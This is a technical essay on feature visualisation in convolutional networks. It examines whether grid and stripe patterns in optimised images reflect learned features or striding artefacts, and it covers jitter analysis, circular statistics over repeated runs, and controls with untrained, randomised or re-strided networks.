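An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, which cites work up to 2021, objects more generally to regularisers. Researchers adjust the program that changes pixels to raise the unit's response, and they keep the adjustments that make its images easier to understand. The essay compares this to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. If researchers choose methods because they produce intelligible images, those images cannot confirm that the network learned intelligible features. The essay adds that nobody has shown that classifiers ignore high-frequency patterns in real photographs, so removing them may remove something the unit uses.

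Szokalski and Modrzejewski openly describe such a procedure. They tuned one group of settings at a time and changed the baseline only when a new setting looked better. For one setting that gave inconsistent results, they ran both versions and reported the better image for each feature. They tuned raw channels and sparse autoencoder features separately. The autoencoder features were extremely sensitive to smoothing, so their final settings omit the total variation penalty and gradient blur. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the final images were selected through many comparisons by eye.

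The essay accepts that exploratory images are still useful, because they can suggest hypotheses and show the most intelligible aspect of what a unit does. Researchers can also check them against dataset images. Stronger regularisation brought out a cable-like structure in one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's features, and that structure also appeared in the dataset images that excited the feature. This supports their reading, but it was not a blind test, because they compared optimised images with dataset examples throughout the study.

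A better reply is to score the images on something other than their appearance. In 2023, Fel and colleagues asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would excite a unit more. People who had first seen MACO images for the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the 2017 method, whose results did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen no images. This is evidence that MACO images carry information about the network. However, the test concerned units for whole object classes, and a participant could choose correctly without knowing whether a fine texture in a MACO image was genuine.

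More realistic images can also produce a weaker response. When Fel and colleagues removed the fading mask, random crops and added noise from MACO, their test network's response rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of the class. They acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the natural spectrum. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* extends its warning about regulariser biases to MACO and VITAL.

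*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reduces or omits random shifts in early layers to get more accurate activation values, although this makes the images less interpretable.

The objection is especially serious for regular patterns, because their appearance reveals little about their origin. An analyst can limit the problem by fixing the blur strengths in advance and publishing the whole series of images with their activations, instead of only the most attractive image.

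## What jitter and shifted inputs can and cannot show

A blur weakens a pattern according to its period, so it fades learned stripes and stripes caused by striding equally if they have the same period. Jitter can separate them because the sampling lattice is fixed to the network, not to the image. If the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each optimisation step, the windows start on different image pixels each time, and any grid they add to the gradient spreads over all positions. A learned feature such as an eye moves with the image. If the unit detects eyes equally well at every position, the gradient keeps strengthening the same image pixels and the eye remains.

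### How random shifts cancel a grid

In each step, the program shifts the image, computes the gradient, and shifts the gradient back before adding it to the image. The layer with three weights of 1 and a stride of 2 gives neighbouring pixels gradient weights of 2, 1, 2, 1. After a shift of 1, the original pixels get weights of 1, 2, 1, 2 instead. If shifts of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average weight is 1.5 at every pixel and the grid disappears.

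For longer periods, treat the grid in the gradient as a wave with period p, and let the shift take each of the T values 0, 1, …, T − 1 equally often. The average of the T shifted waves is a wave with the same period, and the fraction of the original amplitude that survives is

|sin(πT/p) / (T · sin(π/p))|

This is zero whenever T is a multiple of p.

| Number of shifts, T | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 16 | Period 32 |
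|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 65% | 91% | 98% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 64% | 90% |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four shifts remove a grid with period 4 but leave one with period 32 almost unchanged, so the range of shifts must cover the longest suspected period, often 32 pixels for a unit near the network's output. The formula applies to one axis. For a wave that varies along both, such as a true chequerboard, the fractions for the two axes are multiplied together.

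A real run draws its shifts at random, so some occur more often than others. After N steps, about 1/√N of the grid remains even if the formula gives zero. That is 2% after 2,560 steps, 6% after 300 and 32% after 10.

The formula also assumes that the gradient is otherwise steady, so the lattice contributes the same pattern at every step. Max pooling and setting negative totals to zero both break this assumption, because the image affects which positions receive a gradient.

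### Jitter in DeepDream and the first formula

*Feature Visualization* credits Mordvintsev and colleagues with introducing jitter in 2015, in DeepDream. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi expressed it as a change to the objective. In place of the response f(I), their method uses

E[f(shift(I, τ))]

where E is the average over all shifts τ, and the horizontal and vertical shifts are each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to T − 1. The program doesn't compute the average. It draws one shift per step and relies on many steps to approximate it. An image that excites the unit at only one exact alignment therefore scores lower than it would without jitter.

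Mahendran and Vedaldi describe jitter as a way to counteract the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. It produced larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's tree frog unit. When they reconstructed images from hidden layers, they switched jitter off after 300 steps and ran 50 more at a tenth of the step size. Those 50 steps can restore as much of a grid as five full-size steps without jitter. They did not use these final steps for feature visualisation, but a program that does could put a faint grid back into the finished image.

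*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, also from 2016, contains the best-known direct comparison. It shows severe artefacts in a DeepDream image made with the network at a fixed position, and reduced artefacts when the position changed at every step. This agrees with the averaging calculation, but the images were judged by eye, and some artefacts remained. DeepDream normally takes only ten steps at each image size, which may be too few for the shifts to cancel.

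Max pooling may also explain part of what remained. With 2×2 windows and stride 2, a value larger than all eight of its neighbours is the largest in every window that can contain it. It receives the full gradient at all four alignments, while the average position receives a quarter. Jitter therefore leaves such isolated points in place.

### The 2017 recipe of shifts, scaling and rotation

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* applies six operations to the image at every step, in this order:

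| Operation | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 16 pixels | reduces edge artefacts |
| First jitter | up to 16 pixels | moves the image relative to the lattice |
| Scaling | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | changes a 4-pixel grid's spacing in the image to between 3.8 and 4.2 pixels |
| Rotation | a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 | tilts the grid relative to the image |
| Second jitter | up to 8 pixels | moves the image again |
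| Cropping | the padding | removes the added border |

Scaling and rotation prevent a grid from lining up with itself between steps. The program leaves the scale unchanged in one step in five and the angle unchanged in one in eleven, so the grid keeps both its original spacing and direction in only one step in 55.

Rotation and enlargement work best on fine grids far from the centre of the image. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 5° rotation moves a point by 8.7 pixels and a 5% enlargement moves it by 5. Both distances exceed the period of a 4-pixel grid, but even the larger is only about a quarter of the period of a 32-pixel grid. Near the centre, neither operation moves the pixels much.

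Scaling and rotation also blur the image slightly, because they compute pixels between the original positions by blending neighbours. Halfway between two pixels, linear blending removes a period-2 pattern completely and leaves 71% of a period-4 pattern, whatever caused it. Whole-pixel shifts move the image without blurring it, so they are a cleaner test of the lattice.

### Checking the jitter range in the code

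A jitter setting of 16 can mean different things in different programs. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula, it gives the 16 shifts from 0 to 15. A visualisation library for PyTorch, documented in *Source code for visual.transforms*, draws shifts from 0 to 16 inclusive. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a notebook containing the DeepDream code, allows shifts in both directions, so its default setting of 32 gives 65 shifts, from −32 to 32. The documentation of Lucent, the PyTorch version of the library used for the 2017 images, also describes shifts in either direction.

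| Source | Shifts for a setting of 16 | Number of shifts | Share of a period-32 grid that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 0 to 15 | 16 | 64% |
| *Source code for visual.transforms* | 0 to 16 | 17 | 60% |
| *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | −16 to 16 | 33 | 3% |
| Lucent, as documented | −16 to 16 | 33 | 3% |

Documentation may not match the code. Lucent's jitter function rejects a setting of 1, which is odd if that setting allows shifts of −1, 0 and 1. The rule would make sense if a setting of d gave shifts from 0 to d − 1, because a setting of 1 would then allow no movement.

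"Up to 16 pixels" in the 2017 recipe is ambiguous in the same way. The recipe's two jitter steps together leave about 52% of a period-32 grid if both move the image in one direction only, and about 2% if they move it in either direction. Scaling and rotation reduce these figures further, but mainly away from the centre.

T can be measured without relying on the description by passing a black image with one white pixel through the jitter function 1,000 times and recording where the pixel lands. The number of different columns is T for horizontal shifts, and the number of different rows is T for vertical shifts. If the white pixel spreads over several pixels, the function is also blurring the image.

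The program's handling of edges is also worth checking. The PyTorch library crops the shifted image, which cuts off the outermost pixels at some shifts, so the grid pattern there cancels less completely. The DeepDream notebook moves pixels that leave one side to the opposite side, so every step includes every pixel.

### Applying jitter to the two first-layer filters

Without jitter, the invented edge filter and stripe filter both produce vertical stripes of period 4. With four equally likely horizontal shifts, the layer's windows can start at any column, so on average the program optimises a version of the layer with a horizontal stride of 1.

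If the objective sums a filter's outputs before the network sets negative ones to zero, neither filter produces stripes, because each filter's horizontal weights sum to zero and the average gradient is therefore zero at every pixel. This is the right result for the edge filter, whose stripes got their period from the stride, but the wrong one for the stripe filter. Stripes with an amplitude of 0.1 change the stripe filter's output by 19.2 at the best alignment and by 0, −19.2 and 0 at the other three, so the changes cancel.

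If the objective uses the outputs after negative totals are set to zero, the four values for the stripe filter are 19.2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 4.8. The next table compares this with stripes 15 pixels apart, roughly the spacing that excites the edge filter most. It assumes stripes of the same amplitude on an otherwise even image, and no bias.

| Filter | Average output for stripes of period 4 | Average output for stripes of period 15 |
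|---|---|---|
| Tuned to a broad edge | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Tuned to stripes 4 pixels apart | 4.8 | 0.7 |

With jitter, broad stripes give a higher objective for the edge filter, and fine stripes give a higher objective for the stripe filter. The two optimised inputs should therefore look different, whereas no amount of blurring made them look different.

The result can therefore depend on whether the program reads the unit before or after negative totals become zero. The tutorial for Lucid, the 2017 library, reads its example units before. Those units are deep in the network, after many layers that have already removed negative values, so their patterns need not cancel the way a first-layer filter's do.

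### Testing the striped example

The test for the 224-pixel image with stripes of period 4 consists of four runs. They use the same settings apart from the shifts, and none includes scaling, rotation or blurring. Each shift is a whole number of pixels, and pixels that leave one side return on the other.

1. Run the optimisation without jitter. Measure the amplitude of the stripes and fold the image to find the position of the bright columns.
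2. Start again from the same noise, with shifts of 0 and 1. This range is deliberately too short.
3. Start again with shifts from 0 to 31, which cover the longest period that the network's layers could produce.
4. Move the starting noise one pixel to the right and repeat the run without jitter. Fold the image again and compare the position of the bright columns with the first run.

The expected results for two extreme cases are below. They assume an amplitude of 0.1 in the first run and 2,560 steps.

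| Run | Stripes come only from a steady grid in the gradient | Unit detects the stripes equally well at every position |
|---|---|---|
| No jitter | amplitude 0.100 | amplitude 0.100 |
| Shifts of 0 and 1 | about 0.071 | about 0.100 |
| Shifts of 0 to 31 | about 0.002 | about 0.100 |
| Starting noise moved one pixel | bright columns stay in place | bright columns move one pixel to the right |

The short range makes the test more informative. Stripes that fall to 71% and then nearly disappear match the formula for a grid of period 4. If the stripes vanish completely at the short range, the cause is probably something other than simple averaging, such as a transform that blurs the image.

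Repeating the third step with only vertical shifts is a useful control. Moving vertical stripes up or down doesn't change them, so vertical stripes produced by a grid should remain at full strength. If they disappear, horizontal averaging can't be the reason.

The one-pixel shift tests what determines the position of the stripes. If the bright columns move with the noise, a fixed grid in the gradient did not set their position. If they stay in place, the lattice controls their position, but the unit may still have learned to detect stripes. Before negative totals are set to zero, the gradients of both invented filters don't depend on the image, so the bright columns would stay in place for either filter.

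A quicker version needs no new run. It compares the gradient for the finished image with the gradient for the same image moved by one pixel. If the stripes in the image move but those in the gradient stay in the same columns, the gradient stripes come from the lattice.

A shift of one pixel is a quarter of a period here, which is easy to see in the folded image. For a grid with period 32, the equivalent shift is 8 pixels. A shift of 32 pixels is a good check on the software because the windows then line up with the image exactly as before, so the bright columns should move with the noise except near the borders. Stripes of period 4 will look as if they have not moved, so the comparison has to use the whole image.

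### When a learned texture disappears

Jitter can remove a fine texture that a unit has learned to detect if the unit's response depends on the texture's exact position. Suppose a unit's response to a fine weave is 40 at one of four alignments and 5 at the other three, while its response to a coarser pattern is 20 at all four. Without jitter, the optimiser can reach 40 with the weave. With jitter, the weave averages 13.75 and the coarser pattern 20, so the weave may disappear from the optimised input even though the trained weights detect it.

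To find out whether this could have happened, one can shift the image made without jitter through all 16 alignments within the 4×4 cell and record the unit's response at each. If the response hardly changes, sensitivity to position can't explain the loss of the stripes. If it is high at only one alignment, either the optimiser may have exploited the lattice or the unit may have learned a texture that it detects only in that position.

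Lucid's tutorial shows how much response jitter can cost. It visualises the same GoogLeNet channel three times, with 512 steps each:

| Transforms | Final value of the objective |
|---|---|
| None | 2,420 |
| Jitter of 2 | 1,853 |
| Padding of 16, jitter of 8, scaling by 0.80 to 1.19, rotation, and a second jitter of 2 | 1,196 |

The small jitter lowered the objective by 23%, and the full set of transforms lowered it by 51%. Some of that drop may have come from losing patterns tied to the lattice, but losing learned details that need an exact position, size or angle would also lower the objective. These are also single runs, and the transforms change the image on which the program measures the response. Scoring all three finished images in the same way, both untransformed and averaged over the alignments, would give a fairer comparison.

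### When an artefact survives

Grid artefacts most often pass the jitter test because the jitter range is too short. GoogLeNet has four layers with stride 2 before the channel in Lucid's tutorial, so the possible grid periods are 2, 4, 8 and 16. If a jitter of 2 means three shifts, it leaves 33% of a grid with period 2 or 4, 80% of one with period 8, and 95% of one with period 16. An analyst who saw a coarse grid survive this jitter might wrongly conclude that the channel had learned it.

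Even if a pattern survives the full range of jitter, training may not have produced it. Jitter removes the lattice's bias towards one position, but the stride may still bias the result towards one period. At any single shift, stripes of period 4 give every window of a stride-4 first layer the same input, so each channel in that layer is constant across its map. If a deeper unit responds very strongly to these uniform maps at one of the four alignments, its average response can still be higher than for stripes of period 5. Optimisation would then tend towards period 4 because of the stride, and the stripes could settle at any position.

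### Jitter in studies from 2025 and 2026

Random shifts are still a normal part of the method in recent studies, including those by Flovik, by Zhu and Cangelosi, and by Szokalski and Modrzejewski. How well they protect against artefacts depends on the range of the shifts. For example, MobileNet's later layers can produce patterns with long periods, so a short range would not rule out the lattice as a source of the grids Zhu and Cangelosi describe.

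Szokalski and Modrzejewski shift the compressed image inside Stable Diffusion, so their jitter can weaken grids from the layers the gradient passes through, but not a grid that the decoder adds afterwards.

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* is an exception because it uses little or no jitter for early layers. ResNet18's first convolution and the pooling layer that follows it both have stride 2, so images made without jitter for later units can contain grids with periods of 2 and 4 pixels.

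Some programs apply these transforms unless the user turns them off. In Lucid's tutorial, a run that omitted the setting ended at 1,151, close to the 1,196 of the run with the full set. Turning the transforms off required an empty list. An analyst who omits the setting may therefore believe that a run had no jitter when it had the full set.

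## Repeated runs and controls with other units, untrained weights and changed layers

With the transforms switched off, the easiest further check is to run the optimisation again from different noise. If the striped image comes back in 20 runs out of 20, the stripes are not an accident of one starting image, but they could still come from the architecture rather than from a learned stripe detector. The first layer's windows start at the same pixels in every run, so a grid in the gradient would also come back every time.

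Separating the explanations requires a change that affects one of them and leaves the other alone. Each of the usual controls changes something different:

| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New starting images | the noise | the unit, the weights and the layers |
| Other units in the same layer | the unit's own filter | the layers, and all the weights below the unit |
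| Random weights | all the weights | the layers |
| Independently trained copy | the initial weights and the order of the training images | the layers and the training data |
| Changed stride or pooling | the sampling lattice, or how a window combines its values | the other weights, or only the training data if the network is retrained |

The step size, number of steps, image size and regularisers should be the same in every run. It also helps to fix the number of runs in advance, to record the period, direction, amplitude and position of any stripes, and to note the runs that have none.

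### Measuring whether the stripes keep their position

The Fourier transform gives the position of the stripes as well as their power. If their brightness follows a · cos(2π(x − x₀)/P), where x₀ is the position of a bright column and P is the period, the transform's value at the stripes' frequency bin has an angle of −2πx₀/P. Reversing the sign gives an angle θ = 2πx₀/P for each run. For period 4, bright columns at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

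Averaging the angles themselves does not work, because 359° and 1° are neighbours but average to 180°. Instead, we draw an arrow of length 1 at each angle and average the arrows. The length of the average arrow is called the mean resultant length:

R = |(1/n) · Σ exp(jθ[k])|, summed over the n runs

R is 1 if the stripes are in the same place every time and close to 0 if their positions are spread evenly. If the positions were random, the probability of an R at least this large would be approximately

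p = exp(−n · R²)

Suppose the bright columns are at position 2 in 11 of 20 runs, at positions 1 and 3 in four runs each, and at position 0 in one. Positions 1 and 3 cancel, so R = (11 − 1)/20 = 0.5 and p = exp(−5), or about 0.007. Random positions would typically give an R of about 1/√20 = 0.22. A handful of runs isn't enough, because even three runs with the same position give a p of only 0.05, and the approximation for p is rough with so few runs.

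R can be low even when the grid is fixed, if light and dark swap places between runs. Ten runs with bright columns at position 0 and ten at position 2 give R = 0, although the stripes always fall on the same columns. Doubling every angle before averaging fixes this, because 0° and 180° both become multiples of 360°, and R rises to 1. Both versions are worth calculating. The angle is also meaningless when a run has no clear stripes, so the analyst should choose a minimum peak height beforehand and report how many runs fall below it.

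### Why a fixed position can be learned

A small p shows that something fixes the position of the stripes, but the cause could be the unit itself. A learned unit may respond to a pattern only at a particular place in its window. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, found such units in VGG-19, including one in the layer conv3_1 that responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its window. With the channel objective, neighbouring outputs would repeat this preference at intervals of one cumulative stride, so the pattern would also keep its position on the lattice.

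Even a slight preference for one position can make repeated runs end there. Cadena and colleagues tested a model of a visual cortex cell that responds at more than 80% of its maximum wherever the stripes lie. Four of six optimisations from random noise still converged on the position that produced the strongest response. Repeated runs can therefore give a high R for a unit whose response hardly depends on position.

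Their remedy is to optimise several images together and reward differences between them:

L = Σ y[i] + α · Σ log P(I[i]) + λ · min d(I[i], I[k])

Here y[i] is the unit's response to image i, P is the probability that a separate model of photographs gives the image, and min d is the distance between the two most similar images in the set. They increased λ until the average response had fallen to 90% of its maximum. If the stripes can take up any position before then, the unit doesn't determine their position. They used a single output because a whole-channel objective is insensitive to shifts by construction. In a strided network, that insensitivity holds only for shifts by whole multiples of the cumulative stride, and only away from the edges.

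With this method, another unit in conv3_1 was found to respond to a dark grid on a brighter background. Its response depended on the spacing of the lines, but little on their position or direction. The layer's cumulative stride is 4, so an analyst judging by appearance alone could easily have dismissed this learned pattern as an artefact. Units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 were far less tolerant of shifts, so a fixed position is probably weaker evidence of an artefact in that network.

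### Comparing positions across units

Other units in the same layer are useful controls because they share the lattice and all the lower layers but have their own learned filters. If 20 units chosen at random all produce stripes in the same columns, the cause is probably something they share. If each unit's stripes stay in the same place across runs, but that place differs from unit to unit, the units' own weights are involved.

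For example, we could run each of 20 units five times, find the average direction of each unit's five arrows, and calculate R from the 20 directions. The right value of n is 20, not 100, because runs of the same unit are not independent. An R of 0.25 gives p = 0.29 with n = 20, but a misleading 0.002 with n = 100.

A grid can come from the layers even when its position differs between units. The gradients of the invented edge and stripe filters have their bright columns at positions 2 and 0, which match only after we double the angles. Other filters could produce grids at any position in the cell. The positions are more likely to match in deeper units, because their gradients all pass through the same first-layer filters, though each unit combines those filters differently.

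A pattern that appears across different units isn't conclusive evidence of an architectural artefact, because the units also share learned weights in the lower layers. If most first-layer filters detect vertical edges, many deeper units may produce similarly striped gradients. Separating the effects of the architecture from those of the learned weights requires a control with untrained weights.

### Images from untrained networks

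The layers of untrained generators and ResNets can produce regular or very fine patterns. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) showed that untrained networks can also produce coherent pictures. They gave VGG-19 random weights and optimised noise until the activity it produced in a hidden layer matched the activity produced by a photograph. For one deep layer, the reconstructions were better after 100 steps than the trained network's were after 2,000. Textures made with random weights were almost indistinguishable from those made with trained ones, although the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged patterns.

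For each layer, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a reference photograph. Weights drawn without this selection also beat the trained network, but their results varied more between samples. In this task the target photograph supplies the content, whereas feature visualisation has no target. The result shows that a clear picture is not evidence of training, but it does not show that optimising an input for a random unit would produce a recognisable image. It also provides little evidence about strided networks, because VGG-19 has no strided convolutions and the experiment used average pooling.

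Another team had tried to make textures with a random VGG and got white noise. He and colleagues suspected that the layers' contributions had the wrong relative sizes, and they succeeded after rescaling each one according to the gradient it produced at the pixels. An untrained control for feature visualisation can fail in a similar way. If random weights make the gradient much smaller, a fixed step size may leave the image almost unchanged, and the absence of a grid is then not evidence that the grid depends on training. Scaling the gradient to the same average size in both networks avoids this problem.

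Cadena and colleagues used untrained weights to test whether tolerance to image changes is learned. They rescaled the responses and distances so that both networks started from the same baseline. All 256 units in the trained conv3_1 layer were more tolerant than the units with random weights. In the trained network, the smallest distance between images could grow by a factor of 2 to 100 while the response stayed above 90% of its maximum. This is stronger evidence of learning than a picture alone, because it compares a measured property in two networks with the same layout. However, it is evidence only about tolerance and doesn't show that every pattern in the images is learned.

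### Randomising the weights one layer at a time

The best-known version of this control comes from work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels in an image that matter most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers successively from last to first. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact.

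When the weights were randomised, maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should if they depend on learning. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back to the image, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Some other methods gave maps that still looked like the original bird after many layers had been randomised. The sizes of the values remained similar, but the correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost at once. People comparing the maps by eye had missed that positive and negative values were no longer in the same places. They could also mistake a grid with light and dark swapped for the original.

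Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network that applies one random 3×3 filter and adds up the positive outputs. Its gradient highlights the edges in a photograph because which outputs are positive changes there. The gradient is constant in uniform regions. The filter has a stride of 1, so the network adds no grid. With a larger stride, the gradient in uniform regions would show the phase-sum pattern instead.

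Both versions can be adapted to feature visualisation. For the striped example, one run could keep the trained first layer and randomise everything above it. If vertical stripes of period 4 still appear for most units, the first layer is enough to produce them. The opposite run would randomise only the first layer. If the stripes still appear, they don't depend on that layer's particular filters.

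As another control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This control is well suited to finding architectural artefacts, which should appear whatever the network was trained to detect. But a network trained this way may still learn filters for edges and textures, so a pattern that appears with both true and shuffled labels could reflect the training images as well as the layers.

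*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images used. When images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for an untrained network, so it passed the test. The original test is still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where randomising the layers changed the maps considerably.

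Randomising a network's weights can give a partial result. In 2024, Herdt and colleagues randomised ResNet34 layer by layer, starting from the last, and scored the maps by deleting the pixels marked as most important and measuring how far the prediction fell. The scores became much worse, but maps from a fully random network still scored slightly better than noise. They took this as a sign that the architecture itself has some influence.

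### What an untrained control can miss

Training can strengthen a grid, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* notes that it can also partly cancel one, so an untrained network differs from the trained one in more than its lack of learned features.

If the untrained network shows a grid of period 4 as strong as the trained network's, the layers are enough to explain the spacing. If it shows no grid, or a much weaker one, training played a part. Training may have created a stripe detector, or it may only have made the phase sums less equal.

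The direction of the pattern is also informative. A first layer with random weights and a stride of 4 has 16 random phase sums in its repeating cell. Of the 15 independent differences among them, 3 produce vertical stripes, 3 produce horizontal stripes, and 9 produce patterns that vary in both directions, so on average only a fifth of the grid's power goes into vertical stripes. If the untrained controls show patchy grids of period 4 and the trained network shows clean vertical stripes, the layers can explain the spacing, but the direction needs another explanation. This comparison needs perhaps 20 sets of random weights, because a single set can produce stripes by chance.

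### Independently trained copies

A learned pattern can recur in a second network with the same layers, trained from different initial weights. An artefact can recur too, because both networks sample the image on the same lattice, so recurrence alone does not distinguish the two.

The analyst also has to find the corresponding unit in the copy by comparing responses to the same photographs, because channel 27 in one network has no particular relation to channel 27 in another. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for 162 networks, but matched 50 dimensions per network instead of single units. Each dimension describes one way in which 22,248 photographs resemble each other. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the dimensions' average match across the other networks ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.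 Untrained networks scored close to the minimum.

The recurring dimensions were much easier to interpret. People found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. But the less shared dimensions contributed just as much to the overall similarity between the networks' representations of different photographs. If a matching unit in the copy lacks the stripes, the original network may still have learned them. The study mainly concerns the second-to-last layer, so it gives only a rough idea of how often units in early layers recur.

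### Retraining with a different stride

Changing the stride directly tests whether the grid comes from the backward pass. If it does, its period should change with the stride. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) also describes a grid from the backward pass.

In a classic 2013 experiment, Zeiler and Fergus removed the aliasing artefacts by retraining the network with half the first-layer stride and smaller filters. For a single network, top-1 validation error fell from 40.5% to 38.4% and top-5 error from 18.1% to 16.5%.

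The stride of the second convolution also changed, to 2, so the cumulative stride at the second layer stayed at 8. Periods of 4 and 8 were therefore still possible in the new network, and only their strength can have changed. The new first layer also had fewer inactive filters and more distinctive ones. Retraining produces new units, so the clean pictures don't show what would have happened to a particular old unit.

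For the striped example, halving the first layer's stride to 2 would be a poor choice if a pooling layer with stride 2 follows, because the two strides still multiply to 4. A stride of 3 is better, since the possible periods with one pooling layer before the unit are 3 and 6. After two pooling layers the cumulative stride is 12, which is divisible by 4, so the test is less clear for deeper units. Cropping the image to 216 pixels lets periods of 3, 4 and 6 all fall exactly on Fourier bins.

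Comparing existing networks can sometimes replace retraining. *Does Explainability Transfer?* considers whether the coarse blocks in Swin's heat maps come from the way Swin shifts its local windows. PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S have no shifted windows but showed blocks at least as strong, so the shifting can't be necessary for the blocks. Such comparisons work well for excluding a suspected cause but less well for confirming one, because architectures usually differ in many ways.

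### Replacing a layer in a fixed network

Replacing one layer while keeping the other weights preserves the original units, but the later layers then receive values they weren't trained on. If the stripes disappear, the replacement may have removed the grid or damaged the unit.

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*, replaced the max pooling layers in a trained VGG-16 with L2 pooling:

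L2(x) = √(g ∗ x²)

Here ∗ means convolution and g is a smooth 6×6 window. The layer squares the values, averages them over the window, and takes the square root. The stride stays at 2. Most of the aliasing artefacts in the images disappeared without retraining.

Hénaff and Simoncelli optimised a sequence of images that led from one picture to a shifted, rotated or enlarged copy by the shortest path through the network's hidden activity. These images were not feature visualisations, but their artefacts still came from optimising pixels through the network, so the result is relevant. It shows that a lattice with a stride of 2 need not leave visible artefacts if the layer smooths enough before it samples. It doesn't show whether the wider window or the change from a maximum to an average mattered more. Hénaff and Simoncelli suggested that retraining with L2 pooling might improve recognition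 but did not test this.

In 2024, Herdt and colleagues measured how much such replacements change a network. In one version, they replaced each strided convolution after the first with two ordinary convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them. They trained only these new parts to reproduce the outputs of the original layers, using ten passes through the training images. The other version needed no training and averaged over four shifts in the forward pass, as their change to the backward pass did there.

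| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with bilinear replacement | Accuracy with averaged shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 73.00% |
| ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples | 57.89% | 57.86% | 56.10% |

In ResNet34, the bilinear replacement reduced the total variation of the gradient by 11.1%, and averaging the shifts reduced it by 21.5%. But averaging also lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a missing grid in the averaged network might mean that the unit no longer works properly. The bilinear version is safer because its predictions stay close to the original's. However, the researchers trained it to match the original on photographs, and optimised inputs can look very different from photographs. Before relying on it, we should check that the unit responds similarly to the finished optimised input in the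 original and bilinear networks.

Neither version, as published, would affect a grid from the first layer, because the researchers did not change that layer. Extending the averaging to a first layer with stride 4 would take 16 shifts, and it would erase stripes of period 4 whether or not the unit had learned them.

L2 pooling avoids this problem because it squares the values before averaging, so positive and negative parts can't cancel. Suppose we run the first layer with a stride of 1, set negative totals to zero, and take the square root of the average squared output. For stripes with an amplitude of 0.1, the two invented filters give:

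| Filter | Stripes of period 4 | Stripes of period 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to a broad edge | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Tuned to stripes 4 pixels apart | 9.6 | 1.0 |

The edge filter now favours broad stripes, and the stripe filter still favours fine ones, so we can use this replacement to distinguish the two without retraining. For a deeper unit, it's worth checking first that the altered network still responds normally to photographs.

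### A pattern repeated across reconstructions

A discussion on the forum of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, shows how these controls can narrow down an explanation without settling it. The discussion is about *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018), in which Palacio, Folz and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph and then reconstructs it with a decoder. They then adjusted the decoder to make the reconstructions easier to classify, using the gradient from a trained classifier whose weights stayed fixed.

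Decoders adjusted for AlexNet and ResNet-50 added a chequerboard to every reconstruction. The pattern was so consistent that reconstructions of two unrelated photographs shared measurable information. The chequerboard didn't hurt recognition. ResNet-50 scored 74.02% on the original photographs, 71.19% on reconstructions made before the decoder was adjusted and 74.94% on those made afterwards. Palacio and colleagues concluded that the classifiers don't use a large part of the image, so the decoder can fill it with a constant pattern.

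In the thread, titled *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacts explain this?*, a participant asked whether the chequerboard was a familiar artefact of transposed convolution. Palacio answered there and in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018). He explained that the decoder does not use transposed convolutions and that its images had no chequerboard before the adjustment. The same decoder also produced almost none when it was adjusted for VGG-16 or Inception v3. These controls make the decoder alone an unlikely cause.

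The participant then pointed out that the gradient passes backwards through the classifier's strides, and that the convolutions in AlexNet and ResNet-50 have larger strides than those in VGG-16. Palacio accepted that this could indirectly produce the chequerboard pattern, but noted that Inception v3 also has convolutions with a stride of 2 and left no visible chequerboard. The participant guessed that Inception v3's parallel branches might weaken the effect.

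The consistency across photographs doesn't distinguish between these views, because both predict it. Inception v3 shows that a stride of 2 doesn't guarantee a visible grid, which fits the phase-sum rule, since the weights matter too. The four classifiers also differ in depth, filter sizes and much else. A more direct test would adjust the decoder for two versions of ResNet-50, trained with different strides in the first layer, and check whether the chequerboard's spacing changes with the stride. The two explanations may also be compatible, because a classifier that samples some pixels less heavily both sends them less gradient and makes less use of them.

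### Predictions for the striped example

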